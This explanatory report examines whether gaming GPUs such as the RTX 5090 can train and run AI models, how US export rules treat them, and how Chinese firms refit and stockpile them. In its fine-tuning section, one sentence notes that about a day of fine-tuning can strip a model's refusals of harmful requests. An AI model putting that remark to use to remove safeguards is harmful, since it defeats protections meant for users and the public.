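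|---|---|---|
| NVLink, B300 | 900 GB/s | 0.16 seconds |
| NVLink, H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0 slot, RTX 5090 | 64 GB/s | 2.2 seconds |
| PCIe 4.0 slot, RTX 4090 | 32 GB/s | 4.4 seconds |
| 10-gigabit office network | 1.25 GB/s | 1.9 minutes |
| 100-megabit home connection | 12.5 MB/s | 3.1 hours |

Suppose the 100 copies together process 4 million tokens per round, a realistic number for a large model. Each copy then computes for about eight seconds before exchanging adjustments, so a delay of two to four seconds would slow the run but not make it impractical. However, an ordinary PC holds only a few cards, so most of the data would have to cross a network between machines, and a fast enough network adds to the cost.

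Home connections are far too slow for this method. Even if each of the 35 cards running a copy of the model had its own connection and sent only its 4-gigabyte share, the transfer would take more than five minutes for every eight seconds of computing. Training over the internet therefore depends on methods that exchange far less data.

IAPS lists driver software, form factor and limited warranty support among the other obstacles to large clusters of gaming cards. It considers them manageable with substantial engineering effort.

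### Work that suits gaming cards

Most other AI work needs far less memory and much less communication. The table includes only the memory for the model and the data structures used to train it, so a real job needs more.

| Task | Memory | RTX 5090s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 70 billion parameters | 1,120 GB | 35 to hold it, thousands to finish within a year |
| Run the finished model at 16 bits | 140 GB | 5 |
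| Run it at 4 bits | 35 GB | 2 |
| Fine-tune it at 4 bits | about 38 GB | 2 |
| Train a model with 1 billion parameters | 16 GB | 1 |

**Inference.** At 4 bits per weight, which usually reduces accuracy slightly, two RTX 5090s can hold the 70-billion-parameter model. Reading all 35 gigabytes of weights for each new token takes about 20 milliseconds if the cards take turns, so one user gets at most about 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. A company serving thousands of users would still prefer data center chips, which have enough memory to handle many conversations each time they read the weights. Very large models are also awkward to run on gaming cards, because a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits and needs 16 cards.

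Nvidia has published timings for FLUX.dev, a model that generates images. At 16-bit precision, the model needs over 23 gigabytes of memory, and an RTX 4090 takes 15 seconds per image. At 4-bit precision, it needs less than 10 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 takes just over five seconds. Image generation was therefore about three times as fast, although the peak computing speed available to the model rose at least fivefold. The memory savings may matter more, because they let the model run on tens of millions of cheaper cards.

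**Fine-tuning.** A developer can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. The 16 bytes per parameter then apply only to the added weights, so 200 million of them take 3.2 gigabytes. At 30 percent of one card's peak speed, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take less than a day. That much training is enough to give a model a new style or specialty, or to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

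**Training small models.** A model with a billion parameters fits on one card. Training it on 20 billion tokens would take about 22 days on one RTX 5090, or about three days on eight. The trained model would be far weaker than a leading chatbot, but good enough for many research experiments and narrow tasks.

### Is the gap growing?

Data center chips have steadily pulled ahead of gaming cards. The table compares the speed of Nvidia's top gaming card with that of a leading data center chip from the same period at multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the results in 32-bit precision.

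| Year | Gaming card | Data center chip | Speed ratio | Memory ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | A100 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | H100 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | B300 | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| 2026 | RTX 5090 | Rubin | 19 | 9.0 |

Nvidia's newest data center chip, Rubin, has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, 12 times the RTX 5090's, according to preliminary specifications. In May, Nvidia (2026) announced that its Rubin systems were ramping up to full production.

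Gaming cards have improved much more slowly. In a like-for-like comparison, the RTX 5090 is 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. The ratios exaggerate the difference in engineering, because the B300 has two large pieces of silicon and uses twice the power of the RTX 5090. Per watt, the B300 is about five times as fast at 16 bits.

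IAPS estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Nvidia's recent chips suggest that this understated the gap, although their peak arithmetic speeds aren't directly comparable with IAPS's estimates because training speed also depends on other factors.

IAPS also explains why the trend could reverse. If gaming cards became the only product that GPU makers could sell to AI developers in China, the makers would have a reason to improve them for AI. Nvidia is already close to that position, since its latest revenue forecast assumes no data center compute sales there. It could cheaply double a card's 16-bit training speed by removing the restriction on 32-bit totals, since the same chip already runs without it in the RTX PRO 6000.

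The evidence so far better supports a growing gap. Nvidia has kept the restriction through three generations of gaming cards, including the one it launched after the US began limiting sales of its data center chips to China. It also has little need for the extra business while customers elsewhere buy all the data center chips it can make. That could change if demand fell or supply caught up, and a policy that relies on gaming cards being bad at training would then depend on Nvidia's product plans.

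## How export controls treat gaming cards

US law lets Nvidia sell most of its gaming cards in China without a license. Of the cards it has released since 2022, only the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 exceed the performance limit for consumer products, and Nvidia has made a slightly slower version of each for China. Many of the cards below that limit would still need a license if Nvidia sold them for data centers.

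The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, has revised its tests for AI chips several times. Nvidia has responded with products that narrowly pass them.

### The 2022 limits

In October 2022 the bureau began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to China. The requirement applied only to chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

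Nvidia's A100 data center chip reached both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090, released the same month as the rule, had a higher TPP of about 5,285. But it exchanges data through an ordinary PCIe 4.0 slot at 64 gigabytes per second, so shops in China could sell it freely.

An interconnect limit makes sense if the concern is large training runs, but this one was easy to design around. Nvidia slowed the A100's link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100, whose Chinese version, the H800, had a TPP more than three times the limit.

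### TPP and density in the 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. It removed the interconnect limit, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a license, and it added a measure called performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in advanced chips. The table shows the limits. 3A090 is the chips' number on the US list of controlled goods, and 3A090.a is the stricter class.

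| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density limit makes it harder to avoid the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres of silicon, a density of 19. If Nvidia split the design into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, under the 4,800 limit, and a Chinese buyer could order four times as many. But each chip would still have a density of 19, so it would still need a license. Nvidia would have to split the H100 into ten chips to get each one's TPP under 1,600, and the buyer would have to pay for ten times as many boards and connections.

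A chip maker can also lower the density by spreading the same speed over more silicon, which is expensive. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 needs about 800 square millimetres of silicon to avoid the stricter class. To avoid both classes, it needs more than 2,900, over three times the largest area a factory can print in one piece.

Gaming chips tend to be small and fast, so these limits would cover many of them. The RTX 5070, the most common card in the Steam survey, has a TPP of 1,976 and a die area of 263 square millimetres. Its density of 7.5 would put it in the same class as the H100.

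The bureau avoided this result by excluding chips with a TPP below 4,800 unless they are "designed or marketed" for data centers. A chip's intended market can therefore matter more than its speed. Nvidia's L40, a data center card, uses the same silicon design as the RTX 4090 and has a listed TPP of about 2,900. A gaming card with the same speed would need no license, but the L40 is on the list of restricted products in an Nvidia securities filing quoted in TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China* (2023).

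The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to other countries that the US government associates with security or arms-proliferation risks, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Officials presume approval of license applications for most of these countries, but they presume denial for China and others under a US arms embargo. They also presume denial for companies headquartered in those embargoed countries, wherever the companies take delivery.

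### Four cards and the limit of 4,800

The table gives each card's peak speed without sparsity and the TPP that follows from it.

| Card | Peak speed (trillion per second) | TPP | Chip area (mm²) | Density | License needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| RTX 4090 D | 588.5 at 8 bits | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | No |
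| RTX 5090 | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 at 4 bits | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 | No |

All four cards have a density above 5.92. The two Chinese versions therefore pass only because their TPP is under 4,800 and Nvidia sells them to gamers. A data center product with the same numbers would need a license.

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D by turning off 11 percent of the RTX 4090's cores. For the RTX 5090 D, it kept all of the RTX 5090's ordinary cores but slowed matrix arithmetic by 29 percent. Games rely mainly on the ordinary cores, so gamers lose very little.

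The RTX 4090 D is 2 percent below the limit and the RTX 5090 D is 1 percent below. Nvidia did the same with data center chips. Its H20, designed for China after the 2023 rule, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the 3A090.b limits of 2,400 and 3.2. A company has a strong incentive to design chips this way, because customers pay for speed and the law doesn't restrict a chip until it reaches the limit.

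Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that allowed AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the bureau did not restrict the RTX 4090 D. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* (2024) corrected an earlier report that a clarification of the rules would block the card. That report relied on a figure for whole computer systems.

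A fixed limit also encourages chipmakers to improve whatever it doesn't measure. The RTX 5090 D, which replaced the RTX 4090 D as the best gaming card legally sold in China, has only 1 percent more TPP. But its memory grew from 24 to 32 gigabytes, and its memory bandwidth rose nearly 80 percent, from 1,008 to 1,792 gigabytes per second. For one person running a 20-gigabyte language model at home, the higher bandwidth raises the maximum speed from about 50 to about 90 tokens per second.

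### The exception for consumer products

Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more can still qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which lets an exporter ship a controlled product without an individual license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes both this new exception and the exemption for consumer chips.

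NAC covers exports to China and other embargoed countries. It excludes any product in the stricter class that is designed or marketed for data centers, so an H100 can never qualify and an RTX 5090 can. The exporter has to notify the bureau at least 25 days before shipping. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required the notice to include:

- the product's TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth
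- a data sheet or other evidence of how the company designs and markets it, especially whether for data centers
- every NAC or license approval for the same end user in the past 12 months
- whether the products will go into a computing cluster and, if so, the cluster's total TPP and who will use it

These requirements suit a sale to one known company much better than a shipment to shops, where nobody yet knows who the end users are. This may be why the exception did not bring the RTX 4090 back to China. The card was eligible on paper, but PC Gamer wrote in 2024 that Nvidia had been unable to sell it there. Nvidia instead made a slower card that needed no notice.

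In April 2024, the bureau added a simpler exception for most other countries, called Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024) describes it as covering less sensitive transactions. ACA has the same exclusion for data center products but doesn't require the 25-day notice. By January 2025, its wording also covered transfers within China, so an ordinary sale from one gamer to another there could qualify. In 2023, TweakTown had guessed that Chinese owners couldn't legally resell their RTX 4090s.

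### The RTX 5090 D V2

In August 2025 Nvidia introduced a new version of the RTX 5090 D for China, the RTX 5090 D V2. It kept the same cores and TPP of 4,750, but its memory fell from 32 to 24 gigabytes and its memory bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second. Aimirul writes in *China reportedly blocks Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 as GPU politics heat up* that Nvidia designed the card to fit US export rules. The published limits can't explain the change, because the first RTX 5090 D already met them and they didn't cover a gaming card's memory bandwidth.

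An unpublished limit is a better explanation. In April 2025 the US government privately told several chip makers that more of their products needed licenses. The Financial Times reported that Intel then told its Chinese customers the new limits were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, 1,100 for data exchanged with other chips, and 1,700 for the two combined. The first RTX 5090 D is well over the memory limit. The V2 is 4 percent under it, and its combined total, including 128 gigabytes per second through its slot, is 1,472, which is also under the limit.

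This evidence is strong but circumstantial. Nvidia told investors that its own notice covered the H20 and chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the RTX 5090 D. Neither company mentioned gaming cards in its account. Nvidia might also have cut the memory to save money, though it kept all 32 gigabytes on the RTX 5090 it sold elsewhere. A bandwidth limit probably prompted the V2, since the new card passes by a narrow margin, as Nvidia had chosen to do before.

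China then blocked the V2, which Nvidia had cut back to comply with US export controls. Peddie (2026), in *Second best not good enough, says China*, reports that Chinese customs told logistics companies and card makers in May 2026 that the card would not receive import approval.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies had broad exceptions, embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of denial, and everyone else could buy limited quantities. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* lists the groups in full. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells'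 *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

Each year, a buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s or 4,000 RTX 5090s.

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and wrote that it would restrict "mainstream computing applications", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions*. He also objected that it would control technology already widely available in gaming PCs.

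Finkle was right that the rule covered technology found in gaming PCs. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 were both in the stricter class, but the rule also extended license exception ACA to consumer products going anywhere outside the embargoed countries, except to companies headquartered in those countries. A shop in Poland or India could have kept ordering RTX 5090s without a license, although PC Gamer at first read the rule as affecting both cards. The rule would mainly have burdened data center chips.

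The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule remained in the regulations for the next 18 months while exporters relied on guidance. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them that companies headquartered in China still needed licenses wherever they were buying, because that requirement predated the rule. The bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

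### The law in December 2026

The 2023 TPP and density limits still determine which chips need a license, but officials have become more willing to grant one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial for some sales to China with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Baker McKenzie (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 as an example and lists some of the conditions, including independent testing in the United States, proof of adequate US supply and checks on who will use the chips.

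An RTX 5090 is far below both figures, but those conditions would be hard to meet for a product sold in shops to thousands of unknown buyers. An Nvidia data center chip with more than twice the TPP may therefore now have an easier legal route into China than the RTX 5090.

The newest change concerns renting. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies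 from China or other embargoed countries. Retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt.

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network as a single system count together toward the threshold.

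The rule covers all products in the 3A090 classes, so it appears to include the RTX 5090. About 1,800 of those cards would reach the threshold. They would draw about a megawatt and cost $12.5 million at $7,000 each. The RTX 5090 D and slower gaming cards are outside the classes, so a data center could rent out any number of them to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold. A pool of cards in private homes also seems unlikely to count as a data center.

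The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. An RTX 5090 shipped to a shop in São Paulo now needs a license exception. The consumer exceptions are older than the Diffusion Rule, and the bureau's summary of the November changes doesn't mention ending them. But the wording that applies ACA worldwide came from the Diffusion Rule, most of which the bureau has now removed, so distributors in those five countries have reason to check whether ACA still covers them.

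An older control can apply even to cards well below 4,800. Since 2022, exporters have needed a license for many ordinary chips and computers if they know the products will go into a supercomputer in China. The bureau defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or half as many 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 1,900 RTX 5090 Ds would reach the 32-bit threshold, since the card kept the full 32-bit speed of the RTX 5090.

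This control depends on what the exporter knows. In its 2023 rule, the bureau wrote that it did not expect sellers to get a statement from every computer user in China, and that computers linked over long distances through the internet were not supercomputers. A distributor that sells 1,900 cards to one company has reason to investigate, but one that sells the same number to 50 shops probably doesn't.

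Congress has considered further controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit authority over cloud computing. That month a House committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers serve American customers first, but Congress left it out of the defense bill it passed in December 2025. Other bills would require chips to report their location. Bills that haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. For gamers, how a bill defines advanced chips matters more than its aim, because a definition based on TPP alone would include the RTX 5090.

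### Choices for rule-makers

A purely technical test is hard to evade by changing a product's name, but it would already cover many gaming cards. Without the question about data centers, the density limit would apply to the roughly 5.5 million RTX 5070s in use. Even the higher TPP limit of 4,800 will soon cover ordinary gaming cards. Nvidia's second-best gaming card went from a TPP of about 1,900 in 2020 to 3,100 in 2022 and 3,600 in 2025. It would reach 4,800 in about two generations at the latest rate of improvement, or in one at the earlier rate.

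A test based on marketing avoids this problem but depends heavily on what the seller says about the product. Nvidia's ban on using GeForce drivers in data centers supports its claim that it makes these cards for gamers, but the ban doesn't change what the hardware can do. The server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 is plainly for data centers, yet the workstation edition could arguably qualify for NAC even though it has the same chip and memory.

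**Raising the limit** would keep ordinary gaming cards out of the licensing system as they improve. The technical argument for it is that TPP ignores the restriction that halves a gaming card's speed in 16-bit training. If TPP counted that restriction, the RTX 5090 would score about 3,350. It is also hard to justify keeping a gaming card out of China while officials consider licenses for the H200. The best reply is that an H200 sale has a known buyer and comes with conditions, while nobody can attach conditions to a card after a shop has sold it. The lower training speed also doesn't matter to someone who wants to run a finished model.

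Keeping the exception does little harm as long as gaming cards remain a poor way to train large models. It also spares the bureau from reviewing sales to millions of people. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule warned that smaller businesses would refuse legal sales because they couldn't understand the requirements. Without the exception, shops and distributors of gaming cards could do the same. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American ones that the rules excluded. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about disadvantaging American companies. Lost gaming sales would no longer threaten Nvidia's research budget, but they could still help a Chinese competitor get started.

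**Narrowing the exception** could mean limiting memory as well as speed, as the unpublished limits of 2025 seem to have done. This would address the main weakness of TPP, which did not count the extra memory in the RTX 5090 D. But Nvidia would probably build cards just below this fixed limit too, judging by the V2. Games also need more memory every year, so the limit would eventually affect ordinary players.

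Rule-makers could instead narrow the exception by quantity. The November rule already has a suitable threshold of 12 million TPP, which about 2,500 RTX 5090 Ds would reach if they counted toward it. Counting every GPU in a data center, however it was marketed, would close the rule's largest gap without affecting people who buy a card for a PC. A quantity limit would be much harder to apply to sales inside China, where a buyer could collect cards from many shops and no single exporter would know the total.

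## How gaming cards have been used for AI in China

Companies in China have run AI on refitted gaming cards since at least 2023, after the US restricted the data center chips they would have preferred. Published reports mostly describe small companies, laboratories and cloud firms buying the cards, mainly for inference. Nobody has published a total for these cards, but the known numbers are small compared with those for smuggled data center chips, Chinese-made chips and servers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

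### The workshops and their customers

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that factories and workshops in China were refitting thousands of Nvidia gaming cards a month for AI. Its sources were two factory managers and two chip buyers (China Economic Review, *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*). One factory handled about 1,000 cards in November 2023 and more than 4,000 in December (Tom's Hardware, *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*). The most popular card was the RTX 4090, which the US had just brought under export controls.

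An ordinary gaming card is too bulky to pack tightly into a server. The refitted versions calculate no faster, but they are thinner and blow hot air out of the back, so several fit side by side.

The customers were mainly listed companies and small AI laboratories, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024). Tom's Hardware adds that these buyers had not stockpiled enough data center chips before the October 2023 controls.

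By TPP, 4,000 RTX 4090s equal about 1,300 H100s. If the factory had kept up its December pace for a year and handled only RTX 4090s, it would have produced 48,000 refitted cards, equal to about 16,000 H100s, which is a useful amount for small laboratories. The Financial Times report gives no such figure for any other factory, so it doesn't provide enough data to estimate a national total.

According to AI Business, Nvidia told the newspaper that taking gaming cards apart was not a viable way to build AI clusters, and an analyst at 86Research compared it to making art with a kitchen knife, which is possible but gives poor results. Nvidia had an interest in saying this, since evidence of successful clusters would have strengthened the case for restricting its gaming cards.

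A factory manager also said that the RTX 4090 D, the slower version for China, performed significantly worse than the RTX 4090 and might not suit training language models. But its rated performance is only 11 percent lower, and Chinese cloud companies were soon using it.

The trade continued with the next generation of cards. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a 2025 video of a factory-scale operation with shelves of RTX 5090s, but one video isn't enough to determine how many cards the factory finished. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s Blackwell gaming GPUs go through blower-style transformation* reports that in January 2026 sellers on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, openly offered refitted RTX 5090s for 29,000 yuan ($4,156). They also offered three cheaper models that Nvidia can legally sell to gamers in China. The refitted RTX 5060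 Ti cost about $100 more than the gaming version, which Tom's Hardware attributes to AI demand.

US law restricts exporting the RTX 5090 to China, but Chinese law does not forbid selling it there. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), based on interviews in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, describes independent repair shops that worked on restricted GPUs as part of their normal business.

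### Cards with more memory

Gaming cards with twice their original memory have also been available in China since June 2024. Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super* reports that a customer found two such models at his cloud computing provider: an RTX 4090 D with 48 gigabytes and an RTX 4080 Super with 32.

The added memory matters most for inference. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on the 48-gigabyte version of the RTX 4090 D but not on the ordinary one. The added memory doesn't change the card's TPP, so the main US test would not distinguish between the two versions.

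The larger RTX 4090 D cost about $2,500 in China, while an Nvidia workstation card with the same amount of memory cost $7,000, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*. The article also reports that cloud companies rented out the 32-gigabyte RTX 4080 Super for 3 cents an hour. At full power, that card uses about 3 cents' worth of electricity an hour if power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so either the reported rental price is wrong or some owners were earning almost nothing.

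By August 2026, gaming cards with added memory had become a regular part of the second-hand market. TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted* gives a price of just over 10,000 yuan (about $1,480) for an RTX 4080 with doubled memory. TweakTown expects the cards to appeal to hobbyists and small operations that can't afford workstation cards. They have no factory warranty, and nobody has shown how well they hold up under constant use.

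### Data centers sell their RTX 4090 Ds

In April 2025, some Chinese data centers were selling their gaming cards, according to Liang and Chen's *China's AI data centers resort to reselling graphics cards* in the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes. The cards were RTX 4090 Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory, and they sold for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (about $2,700 to $5,500), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

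A data center needed to use at least 70 percent of its capacity to make a profit, and many were using less than 20 percent. Recovering a card's cost by renting it out would have taken three to five years, so selling it brought in money much sooner. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* suggests that some operators may also have been making room for newer equipment better suited to inference.

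China had idle cards but still lacked some of the computing power it wanted. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes a glut of "low-quality compute" alongside a shortage of high-quality compute. Companies and local governments had rushed to buy GPUs and often deployed them badly. Leading developers wanted large clusters of well-connected chips, for which a rack of gaming cards was a poor substitute.

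The resale reports are the best evidence that gaming cards had entered Chinese data centers in commercial quantities, despite Nvidia's license terms. They do not include the number of cards the data centers owned or sold.

Gaming cards also compete with old data center chips for inference work. After China discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, demand surged for second-hand A100s and H100s that firms could rebuild into cheap inference systems, according to Tom's Hardware.

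### How large a stockpile could become

Before 2025, IAPS simulated what would happen if Chinese buyers set out to acquire as many high-end gaming cards as they could by 2035. It modeled three scenarios:

- **Baseline.** The buyers import cards legally, but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter US controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chip making largely succeeded and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
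- **Massive investment.** The buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because US officials would probably respond to imports on that scale, and used it as an upper limit.
- **Improved enforcement.** The buyers can import fewer cards legally and have to get others through illicit trade.

In the simulations, stockpiles reached hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. It also expected data center chips to remain three to five times as fast as gaming cards at training large models.

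IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Outside estimates are that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About 47,000 RTX 4090s could do that in 100 days if they ran at 30 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit training. The factory in the Financial Times report would have refitted that many cards in a year at its December pace. But sustaining that speed across so many gaming cards would require fast networks between thousands of machines, so a real project would need more cards or more time.

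The incentive to stockpile gaming cards depended mainly on the alternatives. IAPS saw little reason to stockpile them, except in the short term, if China could make enough AI chips and good software for those chips. Smuggled chips and foreign cloud services would reduce the incentive further.

In its forecast, IAPS assumed that Chinese AI chips would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards, and this assumption has held up well. On 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's Ascend 910B has 0.34 times the performance of an H100, and an RTX 4090 has 0.33 times. Huawei's newer 910C has about 0.77 times.

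These figures for Huawei come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which in April 2026 put the total for Chinese-made chips at about 904,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth of that would be 181,000 H100-equivalents, or about 540,000 RTX 4090s. The one factory with published figures would have needed more than 11 years to refit that many cards at its December pace. Many workshops together might have refitted that many, but no published report describes one buyer with a stockpile close to that size.

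The price advantage that IAPS expected has been much less stable. In January 2026, a refitted RTX 5090 sold for $4,156, or about $9,800 per H100-equivalent. Smuggled H100s had sold for around $50,000 each in one reported deal, so the gaming card was far cheaper even after allowing for its slower training. By May, Peddie was citing illegal sales of RTX 5090s at 91,999 yuan (about $13,500) each, or $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Adjusted for half the effective speed in 16-bit training, that is $64,000, more than the smuggled H100s had sold for.

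China's own government has also become an obstacle. In 2025, it told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and in 2026 its customs authority blocked the RTX 5090 D V2. Board makers told the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC that they had received no explanation. In IAPS's three scenarios, by contrast, the main threat to the buyers' supply is tighter US policy.

### Gaming cards and China's other sources of compute

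ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies by any route. Its central estimates and 90 percent ranges, in H100-equivalents, were:

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of data center chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled data center chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made AI chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
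| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |
| Gaming cards | Not counted | |
| Workstation cards | Not counted | |

The table omits gaming cards, and the size of that omission depends on whether one counts all of them or only those used for AI. If a fifth of the world's gaming cards were in China, they would have about 2.4 million H100-equivalents of peak speed, nearly as much as everything in the table. But almost all of them would be in gamers' PCs and internet cafes. Only the cards used for AI matter here, and nobody has measured how many there are.

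A companion article by ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing Chinese companies needed to train and run their models, which in principle includes work done on gaming cards. It also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement can't rule out a substantial contribution from gaming cards, which the first count left out, because the second estimate assumes that the whole fleet is busy 20 percent of the time. Changing this to 25 percent would lower the estimate by more than 500,000 H100-equivalents.

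Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips that US indictments and press investigations allege were smuggled, and reaches a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The cases it lists involve data center chips such as the A100, H100 and B200, and none involve gaming cards. Matching the total would take about 900,000 RTX 4090s.

Two cases make up almost 90% of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than it had imported. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

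Epoch also allowed for undetected smuggling. It made one estimate from chips leaving legal supply chains and another from the number of sellers in China and how much they sold. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The think tank CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, according to its summary, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

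Trade records give much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Its summary doesn't separate gaming cards from data center chips, but even if every chip had been an RTX 4090 at $2,000, the shipments would have held only about 6,700 cards. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. At about $30,000 each, those were probably data center chips.

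In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Domestic production has since become the largest source of AI chips inside the country. ChinaTalk warns that Chinese chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek reportedly gave up training a model on Huawei's chips because they were unstable and communicated poorly with each other.

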